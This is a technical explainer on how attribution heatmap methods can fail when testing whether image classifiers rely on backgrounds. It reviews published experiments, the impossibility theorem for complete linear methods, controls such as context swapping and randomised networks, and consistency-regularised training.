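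The networks trained with the clue used it. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, was 0.92 when the watermark was a clue and 0.79 when it was balanced. The networks trained on balanced watermarks scored 0.89 in both cases. A faithful map should reflect this difference in how the networks use the watermark.

Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute attribution score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. For five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, this ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, regardless of how the network was trained. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio. The difference between networks that had learned the watermark as a clue and networks trained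 with balanced watermarks explained at most 3%.

These figures don't prove that all the attribution to the watermark was wrong. Clark and colleagues compared the maps with what was informative in the training data, not with how much the watermark changed each network's output. Networks that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.87 when half the pictures had one, so the watermark must have affected their output somewhat. Taking absolute values also hides whether the watermark counted for or against a class.

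In another experiment, Clark and colleagues kept the pictures the same but reversed the brightness scale, so that 1 stood for the darkest pixels and 0 for the brightest. They trained new networks, which performed about equally well. The watermark, which brightens the picture, now lowered the ratio for the SHAP variant and for one form of LRP. It did the same for Integrated Gradients, except in the networks trained without watermarks. The change of scale probably affected these methods because they multiply by a pixel's value or by its distance from a baseline, as gradient times input does.

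A changed-context pair can cause the same error. Suppose two background pixels have gradients of 1 and −1, and a switch from dark grass to bright sand raises both values from 0.2 to 0.8. Their effects cancel, so the class score doesn't change. But their total absolute attribution under gradient times input rises from 0.4 to 1.6, which lowers the object share. A tester might wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the sand.

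### Heat on pixels the network cannot see

Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation check, but it can give credit to parts of a picture that never affect the output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau showed this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (IJCAI 2025) by modifying a VGG16 network. They set to zero the weights that connect the bottom 9 rows of its last 14-by-14 grid to the final layers, then trained it on ImageNet. Each cell in the remaining rows responds to a wide area of the picture, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the picture, had no influence on the output.

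This was still a capable classifier. The correct class was among its top five for 87.0% of photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the block. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then gave it pictures with two objects of the same class, one in view and one in the blind strip, and computed

μ = ‖scores in the blind strip‖ / ‖all scores‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. A faithful map gives 0 and a completely flat one gives √0.24 = 0.49. On pictures assembled from photographs, the average was 0.20 for Score-CAM, 0.23 for Grad-CAM and 0.29 for Grad-CAM++. EigenCAM's 0.52 was slightly worse than a flat map. HiResCAM scored exactly 0.

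Grad-CAM puts heat in the strip for the same reason it fails on DiFull, which is that it uses a single weight for a whole feature grid. HiResCAM uses a separate gradient for each position, and that gradient is zero in the blocked rows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues enlarged all the maps to full size before scoring them, so the enlargement can't be the reason for the heat. They also proved that in a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever there is something in the picture, even in the half that the network can't use.

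How much an unreliable attribution method distorts a consistency test depends on what the new background contains. Bare sand shares few features with a dog, but if the beach has a second dog on it, the method could assign that dog a lot of heat, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the classifier used it. Standard ResNets avoid this fault, as explained earlier.

### Noise between runs of LIME

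LIME fits its linear model to a random sample of altered pictures, so two runs on the same picture give different scores. Suppose it hides each patch with probability ½ and weights all the altered pictures equally. When there are many more altered pictures than patches, the standard error of a patch's coefficient is roughly

2σ / √n

where n is the number of altered pictures and σ is the standard deviation of the part of the output that the linear model can't fit. With σ = 0.2 and n = 400, the standard error is 0.02, and the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02 = 0.028. If the coefficient for the dog's head rises from 0.10 on the lawn to 0.14 on the beach, the increase could easily be noise, and reporting it as a change in the model would be a false alarm.

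Halving the noise takes four times as many samples. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) drew 100 samples for each LIME explanation in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which would give a standard error of 0.04 in this example. Fixing the random seed makes repeated runs agree, but only because each run repeats the same sampling error. LIME also derives its patches from the picture, so a new background can move the patch boundaries around the dog. The two maps then show scores for slightly different regions.

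### Backgrounds that the maps miss

A method can also overlook a background that decides the prediction. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added an artificial clue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. To check whether a network relied on the clue, they added it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the clue's class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every clue.

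The maps highlighted the visible clues. For hand X-rays with a tag, the spurious networks' maps had an average SSIM between 0.65 and 0.81 with an ideal map that marked only the tag. For the blurred background, all four methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) performed poorly on every measure.

Blurring the background keeps the object fixed and changes its context, so the result applies directly to consistency tests. A plausible explanation is that blur removes edges and contrast, so a method that follows visible structure finds little to highlight in the background. The heat could then stay on the dog while the network responds to the blur, and the test would give a false pass.

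The tag produced the opposite error. Normal networks' maps of tagged hand X-rays still had an SSIM of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal tag map. Guided Backpropagation, which was the best at marking the tag when the network used it, was also the worst at leaving it out when the network did not. Some of this highlighting may be faithful, since a tag could shift the class score without changing the predicted class. But a developer who saw only the maps would have had trouble telling normal networks from those that used the tag.

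The 200 participants in a user study had similar trouble. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For spurious networks, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, even when they knew about the possible clues. The maps made participants more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, obtained stronger guarantees about what the networks used. They randomly reassigned the labels of bird photographs, then added an alteration, such as a blur or watermark, to every picture in one of the new classes. Only the alteration could now predict the label, so any network with high accuracy had to be using it. Among networks with more than 95% accuracy, no attribution method consistently put close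 to 100% of its score on the altered region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture, compared with the 40% expected from a map that scored every pixel equally.

### *Lost in Context*

In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari and Mopuri (2024) changed the backgrounds of thousands of photographs and measured both accuracy and attribution. They took the Original, Only-FG, Mixed-Same, Mixed-Rand and Mixed-Next versions of 3,602 photographs from ImageNet-9. They also built ImageNet-CS, a dataset of 10,149 pictures in which fog, snow, motion blur, noise or coarse pixels cover each photograph's own background. The context filled more than 30% of the frame in every picture they used.

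They tested five classifiers. ResNet50-IN9L had trained only on ImageNet-9, while the others had seen the full ImageNet or more. These are their accuracies in per cent, with the five kinds of damage to the background averaged in the last column:

| Model | Original | Only-FG | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Damaged background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 95.9 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 83.8 | 82.1 | 93.4 |
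| ResNet50-IN9L | 95.8 | 84.5 | 90.7 | 76.2 | 72.2 | 90.4 |
| ResNet101 | 96.9 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 84.8 | 94.6 |
| EfficientNet | 95.4 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 76.8 | 74.1 | 91.7 |
| Vision transformer | 96.5 | 84.9 | 89.3 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 94.3 |

Replacing or removing the background did more harm than damaging it. The gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which controls for the effects of cutting and pasting, was 5.8 points for ResNet50 and 14.5 for ResNet50-IN9L. ResNet50-IN9L, which had less training data, therefore relied much more on the background's class.

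Adhikari and Mopuri then computed maps for the predicted class with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers. They scored the maps by object share and its complement, context share.

For correctly classified pictures, the split of attribution between object and context stayed nearly constant across backgrounds. Adhikari and Mopuri see this as a sign that the methods struggle to distinguish irrelevant contexts, but it could equally be correct behaviour. Selecting correct predictions leaves the pictures in which the new background mattered least, and a faithful map might well keep the same split for those. Adhikari and Mopuri didn't report how the class scores changed, so the result could be a true pass or a false one.

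The maps showed some sensitivity. The context's share of the score was higher for misclassified pictures, by about 20% on ImageNet-9 and about 10% on ImageNet-CS. The maps for these pictures explain the wrong class that the model predicted, so a background that led to the mistake should receive more of the score.

The maps also differed between models in the direction expected from their accuracies. Under Score-CAM, the context's share was above 60% for ResNet50-IN9L in every version of ImageNet-9 and below 40% for ResNet50. But one of those versions, Only-FG, has black backgrounds that show no scene, so evidence from the scene can't explain the whole difference.

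When the background was black, the context still received more than 30% of the attribution, though Adhikari and Mopuri had expected almost none. The share stayed high when they replaced the black with noise or a uniform average value, and the effect appeared in both convolutional networks and transformers. They concluded that the methods assign importance to context regardless of what it contains.

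### How much heat an enlarged map spills

Some of that 30% comes from how software enlarges a map. For a picture 224 pixels wide, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM usually get a 7-by-7 grid from a ResNet50, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Bilinear enlargement places each cell's score at the cell's centre and blends neighbouring scores between centres.

Suppose a square object 96 pixels wide exactly fills a block of 3 by 3 cells, and the map gives those cells a score of 1 and all others 0. Along a horizontal line through the middle of the object, the enlarged score is 1 between the centres of the outermost object cells, falls to ½ at the object's edge, and reaches 0 another 16 pixels out. The score beyond each edge forms a triangle of area ½ × 16 × ½ = 4, and the total along the line is 96, so the share inside the object is 88/96 = 0.917. The same happens vertically, so 0.917² = 0.84 of the score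 stays on the object and 16% falls on the context, even though the context scored 0 in the original grid.

Real objects rarely line up with the grid. In the last column below, the object sits half a cell off the grid in both directions, and each cell's score is the fraction of the cell that the object covers.

| Width of square object | Part of picture covered | Score outside, aligned | Score outside, shifted |
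|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 8% | 23% | 44% |
| 96 pixels | 18% | 16% | 31% |
| 128 pixels | 33% | 12% | 23% |

For a small or medium-sized object, enlargement alone could produce most of the 30% in *Lost in Context*, and legs and tails would add to the spill. That figure is therefore weak evidence that the methods attribute importance to the background itself.

Enlargement doesn't fully explain the share of attribution that falls on the context. It predicts a smaller share for larger objects, but Adhikari and Mopuri found similar shares for objects that filled less than 20% of the picture and objects that filled 30% to 50%. A transformer with a 14-by-14 grid should spill about half as much attribution into the context. Guided Backpropagation works at the level of pixels, so it needs no enlargement.

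Information about the object can also spread into neighbouring cells inside the network, so a late-layer map could highlight a cell over the black background because that cell contains information about the dog. Wang and Lu also found this kind of spread in a second dataset, UrbanCars, where the cues are the background and an extra object in the scene.

The black area may itself also affect the prediction. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model can legitimately use the absence of something. In their example, positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, so an empty top edge is good evidence for "negative". Similarly, a classifier might use the lack of water as evidence against "fish".

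### When the model subtracts the background

Adhikari and Mopuri suggest another explanation for the heat on blank backgrounds: attribution methods give credit to suppressors. A suppressor is an input that carries no information about the label but helps a model remove noise from another input.

For example, let z be an animal's own brightness, which reveals its class, and let n be the light on the day of the photograph, which brightens the whole scene. The object region reads z + n and the context reads n. A good model subtracts one from the other:

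f = (z + n) − n = z

When z = 2 and n = 3, the object has the value 5, the context has the value 3 and the output is 2. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both attribute 5 to the object and −3 to the context.

Whether the −3 is an error depends on what the map is for. It is correct as an account of the model, because the output falls by 1 if the context's reading rises by 1 while the object's stays the same. A map that gave the context zero would omit a necessary part of the model's calculation.

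The −3 is misleading as a guide to which parts of the picture are informative. The light is independent of the animal's class, so nobody could guess the class from the context alone. Someone looking for shortcuts might see the background highlighted and conclude that the model identifies animals by their surroundings. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" such a model would be unnecessary and could reduce its accuracy, and that attribution methods alone can't distinguish this case from a real shortcut. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, call such scores false positives and offer a method that reduces them.

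A consistency test for faithfulness has to accept the −3, because faithfulness is about what the model relied on. A test for shortcuts should not penalize the model for it.

Suppressors also affect the results when a tester pastes the object into another scene. The object's reading stays at 5, but a darker scene might have a reading of 1 instead of 3, so the output rises from 2 to 4. The object's score stays at 5 and the context's changes from −3 to −1. If the tester uses absolute values, the object's share rises from 5/8 = 0.63 to 5/6 = 0.83. The model still applies its usual lighting correction, but the new scene's lighting doesn't match the object's. This mismatch may cause some of the accuracy loss on pasted pictures.

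A black background has a value of 0, so the output is 5. With a black baseline, the context's score is 0. With a typical background of 3 as the baseline, the score is +3, because the output is 3 higher than it would be on that background. A heatmap that highlights a blank background can therefore be faithful for some baselines.

The watermark experiment gives a reason to doubt that suppression is the main cause of unexpected heat. Attribution on the watermark was lower for networks trained with balanced watermarks than for networks trained without watermarks. If suppression were the main cause, it should have been higher, because training with balanced watermarks encourages a network to learn to subtract them.

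### The impossibility theorem

The faults so far belong to particular methods. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit for every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness again means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, or its average output over the baseline inputs if there are several. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

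The theorem concerns how the output responds when one feature changes within a distance δ of its current value. A user has two hypotheses about this, such as "the output stays flat" and "the output rises", and must choose between them from the attribution scores alone. Two assumptions are necessary:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range being tested. A black baseline usually meets this condition for a pixel that isn't close to black.
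2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any given behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units of reasonable size meet this condition when the behaviour near the input is also piecewise linear.

Under these assumptions, every decision rule based on the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is calculated for the worst model that fits the true hypothesis. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

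The proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, some model has both. One feature is enough to see why. Let the current value be 1 and the baseline 0, so that completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). These four models behave differently around 1:

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Effect of a small change at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises until 0.5, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
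| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output changes |
| Flat everywhere | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Falls until 0.5, then rises again | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output changes |

A score of 1 or 0 doesn't show whether the output is sensitive to the feature near its current value, because the score depends on what the model does at the baseline, which may be far from the input being explained.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, so it also applies to a context made up of many pixels. If the feature in the table is the brightness of the lawn, we can't tell from its score whether a slightly brighter lawn would change the prediction. A context score, whether zero or high, therefore doesn't prove whether changing the context would change the model's output.

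The guarantee fails in the worst case, but that doesn't show how the methods do on ordinary networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried to infer from the scores whether the output was sensitive to a feature and in which direction it would move. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. Each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, though, and errors might partly cancel when a tester adds up the scores over a whole background, so the results are weaker evidence about the object share.

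The theorem doesn't cover methods that lack completeness, such as Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. It also doesn't apply to simple enough classes of models, such as linear models, where the scores give the exact effect of each feature.

It also concerns the map of a single input, whereas a consistency test compares two. If a model adds separate contributions from the object and the context, f = g(o) + h(c), any complete and linear method gives the context a score of h(c) minus the average of h over the baseline. When the context changes from c to c′, the baseline term cancels and the score changes by exactly h(c′) − h(c), which correctly measures the effect of the new background. But the model's output changes by the same amount, so the tester can get this number by running the model twice, without computing a map.

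## How to tell a faulty method from a model that uses context

If the attribution scores for a dog drop when the background changes from a lawn to a beach, one failed test isn't enough to tell whether the classifier changed how much it relies on the dog or the attribution method made an error. A calculation with made-up numbers shows why.

### What one failed test is worth

Suppose the classifier's reliance on the object changed in 20% of pairs. A reliable method flags 90% of those pairs as inconsistent and wrongly flags 10% of the others. An unreliable method flags half of each, like a coin toss. The tester doesn't know which kind of method they have and considers both equally likely. In 1,000 tests, half with each kind, the counts would be:

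| Method | Pairs where reliance changed | Flagged | Pairs where it did not | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 100 | 90 | 400 | 40 |
| Unreliable | 100 | 50 | 400 | 200 |

Of the 380 flags, 140 belong to pairs where reliance changed, so after one flag the chance that reliance changed is 140/380, or 37%. If the tester knew that the method was reliable, only the first row would count, and the chance would be 90/130, or 69%. A flag also lowers the chance that the method is reliable from 50% to 34%, because only 130 of the 380 flags come from a reliable method.

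Testing more pairs does not solve the problem by itself. When reliance changes in 20% of pairs, the reliable method flags 26% of all pairs and the unreliable one flags 50%, so a tester who knew the 20% figure could tell them apart with enough tests. But if reliance changed in half of the pairs, the reliable method would also flag 50%. A 50% flag rate could therefore come from a good method on a model that often uses context or from a useless method on any model.

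The tester learns more by testing the model directly to see whether reliance changed in a given pair. If it didn't, a flag lowers the chance that the method is reliable from 50% to 10/60, or 17%. If it did, a flag raises that chance to 90/140, or 64%. Suppose the tester has three pairs in which reliance changed and three in which it didn't, and the method gets all six right. A reliable method does this with probability 0.9⁶ = 0.53 and an unreliable one with probability 0.5⁶ = 0.016, so the chance that the method is reliable is now 97%. This assumes the six results are independent, which they would not be if all six pairs showed the same dog.

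### The controls

| Control | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the context and record the output | The new context left the output unchanged | Which part of the context mattered |
| Run the same test on an untrained network | The result comes from the picture or the method's design, not from what the network learned | Faults that appear only in trained networks |
| Compare with random regions and random maps | An arbitrary map would have done as well | A map that beats chance but is still wrong |
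| Repeat the runs | The difference is sampling noise | An error that recurs in every run |
| Use methods of different kinds | The result is a quirk of one method | An error that the methods share |

### Swapping the context and recording the output

*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) tested a seal detector by placing 44 seals in 15 new environments each. The detector missed the seal in 42 of the 660 pictures (6.4%), but the rate varied with the environment. It missed 31.8% of the seals on beaches and 18.2% of those among rocks, and almost none in offices, cities or deserts. A tester who looked only at the overall rate, or tried only offices, could have concluded that context made little or no difference.

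Even the beach result is not clear evidence that the detector relies on context, because the sand, rocks and snow sometimes obscured the seal's features. The detector also labelled parts of some backgrounds, such as clouds, as seals. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detectors, avoids this second problem by using only natural backgrounds with no detectable objects, so any detection in the combined picture should come from the original objects.

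Another direct measurement is to show the model the background without the object. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) took networks trained on farm photographs and tested them on small patches from the corners and centre of each picture. On a dataset called OpenSprayer, accuracy averaged 70.2% on the patches, compared with 93.4% on whole pictures. Some patches, especially those from the centre, may have contained part of the plant. A network that can classify a picture from its background also may not do so when the plant is visible, so the tester still needs to replace the background while keeping the plant the same.

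The edit itself can also change the output. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) found that a classifier labelled the background patches "spider web" in one photograph of a spider on its web. When a mask covered the spider, those patches changed to "garden spider". The same mask caused the same change after an image editor had removed the spider, so the change doesn't show that the model infers a hidden spider from its web. The shape or position of the mask was apparently enough. This is a single picture, but it shows why a tester should make the same edit where there is no object to hide.

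### Testing against an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many spots that some matched by chance, and the researchers had not corrected for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks have the same weakness, because many methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights.

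Its remedy is to test each finding against an explicit alternative. The tester chooses a number T that measures how well the explanation fits, computes it for the trained network, and repeats the whole analysis on B randomised networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to get a result below the usual threshold of 0.05.

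One of its experiments shows why beating chance is not enough. The experiment trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the internal values of BERT, a language model. At every layer, the probes did better than chance, but the test could not distinguish them from probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Much of the information a probe uses may come from the words themselves and survive a pass through random layers. An attribution map can similarly get its shape from the edges in the picture.

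For attribution methods, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests letting the test statistic T be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of interventions. In a consistency test, the interventions are context swaps. In the p-value formula, each random network supplies both the maps and the measured effects, so a perfectly faithful method would have a high p-value because it would describe the random networks correctly too. To find out whether the maps reflect what the trained network learned, the tester should keep the effects measured on the trained network and replace only the maps. If maps from random networks predict those effects equally well, the trained network's maps add no information about them.

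Recent papers on attribution use simpler versions of this control. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, randomised the network's classifier and last feature block. SmoothGrad's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reran its whole procedure on fully randomised networks, and the selected regions barely overlapped with those for the trained network.

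A network with random weights is an extreme alternative, since it can't recognise dogs at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends randomising a single block, shuffling the training labels, or using a partly trained network, and notes that each tests something different. To test for the use of context, a more informative comparison would be a network trained on the same dogs with the backgrounds shuffled between classes. It could still recognise dogs, but lawns would have done little to help it classify images during training.

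Even a perfect statistical test leaves some uncertainty, because several explanations can fit the same observations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a model whose input X is 0 or 1. The model copies X to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. To tell them apart, the researcher has to force A to 1 while X is 0. The output then becomes 1, but the explanation based on B alone predicts 0.

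The same applies to the cow detector. If every cow in the test pictures stands in a pasture, more pictures like these will not show whether the detector relies on the pasture. The tester can find out by running the detector on two pictures, one of a cow on bare ground and one of an empty pasture.

### Random maps and a detector that barely responded

A faithful map should identify regions that matter more to the model than regions chosen without looking at it. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to software that detects AI-made photographs in product reviews, where a fake picture can get someone a refund. They wanted to know whether a heatmap could serve as evidence when a customer appealed.

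They blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the detector's raw score fell. Then they did the same for three maps that ignore the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre, and an outline of the picture's edges. A method passed if blurring its top regions lowered the score more than blurring the random map's did, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

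With the first detector, no method passed on photographs that an AI tool had partly edited. The detector had called 96 of the 100 edited photographs real, so its score was low almost regardless of which regions were blurred. RISE, which assigns importance to regions that were visible when the score was high, gave no region a positive score in those 96 photographs.

Kuturin and colleagues repeated the test with a better detector, which caught 75 of 200 edited photographs. This time, 12 of the 15 methods beat the random map on edited photographs, and 8 beat it on entirely AI-made pictures. The methods had not changed, so the team concludes that the earlier negative result depended on the detector. In a consistency test, a classifier whose output hardly changes could also make a good attribution method look useless. The tester should check that the model responds to some edits before concluding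 that the method is faulty.

No Grad-CAM variant beat the random map on either set of pictures, even with the better detector. These methods may suit this task poorly, since the traces of AI generation are spread across the picture rather than concentrated in an object. The result is weak evidence about how they would perform on pictures of dogs on lawns.

The maps that ignore the detector were much harder to beat on location. The edge map had its highest point inside the edited region 65% of the time, more often than any method that returned a usable map for every picture. The centre blob nearly tied with the best method at ranking edited pixels above the rest. Edits tended to be near the middle of the frame, as pasted objects often are in consistency tests. A tester who reported only the methods' location scores could easily have mistaken the effect of this placement for insight into the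 model.

Kuturin and colleagues also warn that passing their test does not make a map faithful. They measured the main results with blur alone, which favours occlusion because their version of it builds its map by blurring patches. On the first detector, replacing regions with the average colour instead of blurring them changed the advantage of their region-based methods from negative to positive, although every confidence interval included zero both before and after the change. With that detector, two methods narrowly beat the random map on fully AI-made pictures, but 2 successes in 26 comparisons is about what chance would produce, so they may be false positives.

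### Repeating the runs

Running LIME several times on the same picture shows the sampling noise in its maps. A deterministic method such as Integrated Gradients gives the same map every time, so the tester has to vary something harmless instead.

Kuturin and colleagues added faint noise to their pictures and compared the resulting maps with the originals. For Integrated Gradients and two versions of Grad-CAM, the lowest rank correlation between a picture's original map and its noisy ones averaged close to zero. If noise changes a dog's map as much as moving the dog to a beach does, the beach result is poor evidence that the model uses context. The tester should also record the model's output for the noisy picture, since the instability may come from the model rather than the attribution method.

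Repeating the test can also give false confidence when the pairs share a picture. For example, testing one dog against ten beaches gives less evidence than testing ten dogs, each on a different beach. One of Kuturin and colleagues' datasets had 368 edited photographs made from only 217 scenes. When they treated each scene, rather than each photograph, as one observation, their confidence intervals widened by 5% to 64%.

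### Using methods of different kinds

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. They compare omitting the method to calling a result statistically significant without naming the test.

Their evidence comes from three networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as tuberculosis and COVID-19. They compared each network's maps at two stages of training, before and after fine-tuning on the X-rays. They scaled each map from 0 to 1, kept the region above 0.2, and measured the overlap between the two stages as intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area. The averages over 2,430 pictures, weighted so that rare diseases count equally, were:

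| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images alone, InceptionV3's overlap fell from 0.720 under LayerCAM to 0.404 under Grad-CAM++. A developer could pick whichever method favoured their product, so Elangovan and Ting want companies to specify the method when they apply for approval of a medical device.

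The reversal involves only the top two networks, since ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods. The overlap also depends on how much of the picture a method highlights. If two maps each cover 80% of a picture, they must share at least 60% of it, so their IoU can't fall below 0.6. Some of the difference between the columns could therefore come from the size of the highlighted regions.

The experiment also can't show which maps were right. Every network classified these pictures correctly at both stages, but more training could have changed how it reached the answer. Elangovan and Ting did not measure what each network relied on, so a low overlap could accurately reflect a change in the model. A consistency test changes the context rather than the stage of training, but the same argument applies, because a consistency score depends on both the model and the method.

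LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are similar methods that both use gradients at a late layer. Methods with less in common can produce maps that differ more. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad found that the regions highlighted by Grad-CAM and LIME on the same photographs often had an IoU below 0.4. They treat agreement between methods as a sign of stability, but not as proof that the maps are correct.

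With the earlier numbers, a flag from one method means a 37% chance that the model's reliance changed. If a second method also flags the pair, the chance rises to 58%, assuming that this method is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable and that its errors are independent of the first method's. If the second method has the same fault and flags the same pairs, the chance stays at 37%. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ could both highlight a second dog on the beach for the same reason, so their agreement would add little evidence. Occlusion would be a better second method because it doesn't use gradients.

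Two attribution methods can disagree without either being faulty. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value, for example, can give the same cow different scores because they define the score differently. Sarpong and Commey trace many apparent failures of attribution to using a method to measure something it was not designed to measure. To find faults, a tester can compare two methods that compute the same quantity in different ways, such as sampled and exact Shapley values for a picture with only a few patches. If they disagree by more than the sampling error, at least one is wrong.

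### If swapping works, why compute a map?

Direct swapping is the most informative of these controls, so one could object that it makes the attribution map unnecessary. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once users have defined exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly can do better than many complex attribution methods. They mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' overall survival. By the reasoning behind their impossibility theorem, a score of zero doesn't guarantee that. Changing the requirement and recomputing the result measures the effect directly.

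The AI-image detector supports the objection. An early version scored 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1. Kuturin and colleagues then saved the AI-made pictures in the same file format as the real ones, and the score fell to 0.7254. The detector had largely learned to tell the formats apart. They discovered this by changing the files and recording the output. A heatmap would have been a poor way to find the clue because it is present across the whole picture.

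Swapping the context shows whether it matters, but not which part of it does. Moving a dog to the beach removes the grass, a fence and the person holding the lead together. If the score falls by 0.3, any of them could be the cause. Replacing one part at a time misses clues that can stand in for each other. If the fence and the grass are each enough to raise the score, removing either one alone changes nothing. Trying every combination of 20 parts would take more than a million runs.

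Replacing parts of a picture one by one is a form of swapping, and it produces an attribution map, because this is how occlusion works. The choice is between measuring each part's effect and estimating it with less computation. In the tests on the better AI-image detector, RISE and occlusion, which both run the model many times, beat the random map by the most. But occlusion took about 45 seconds per picture, while one of the quicker methods took 0.15 seconds and still beat the random map.

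A quick map is therefore most useful for suggesting what to test. If it highlights something irrelevant, the tester wastes a few runs checking it, but if it leaves out the part that matters, the tester may never check that part, as could happen with the blurred backgrounds that attribution maps failed to reveal. Adebayo and colleagues advise developers who suspect a visible clue to compute maps for pictures that contain it, and for the class that it favours. They found the methods ineffective when the developer didn't know what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this, arguing that some explanations may help to detect unknown clues.

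Swapping also has limits. Kuturin and colleagues could not fill in regions with a generative model because the new pixels would have contained the traces that their detector looks for. For an ordinary dog classifier, the tester can combine the two approaches. Suppose the map assigns most of the context's score to the fence. The tester replaces the fence with more lawn, then does the same with equally large patches chosen at random from the rest of the background. If the score for "dog" falls by 0.25 without the fence and by an average of 0.02 without the random patches, the fence affected the score, whether or not the attribution method is reliable in general.

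## Training a model to give consistent maps

If a classifier's heatmaps change with the background, a developer can try to fix the classifier by adding the consistency test to training and penalizing the model whenever the map changes in a way it shouldn't. Pillai and Pirsiavash (2021) did this with Grad-CAM in *Explainable Models with Consistent Interpretations*. They believe a map can be inconsistent for at least two reasons: the attribution method is wrong, or the model is making its decision in an unwanted way. For example, if most training photographs of fish show a person holding the fish, the model may rely on the person's hand. Many other researchers work on better attribution methods, so Pillai and Pirsiavash take the method as given and try to correct the model.

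### One photograph and three distractors

Each training step starts with a labelled photograph, such as one of a keyboard:

1. Compute the photograph's Grad-CAM map for "keyboard" and scale it so that its values add up to 1.
2. Pick three random photographs from other classes as distractors, and place all four photographs in random cells of a 2-by-2 grid.
3. Compute the grid's Grad-CAM map for "keyboard" and scale it in the same way.
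4. Build a target map with the photograph's own map in its cell and zeros in the other three.
5. Add the difference between the grid's map and the target to the usual classification loss.

The full loss is

L = cross-entropy(f(x), y) + λ · Σ |g(c) − t|

where x is the photograph, y its label, c the grid, g(c) the grid's map, t the target and λ the weight of the new term. The cross-entropy term covers only the single photograph, so the network never has to classify a grid.

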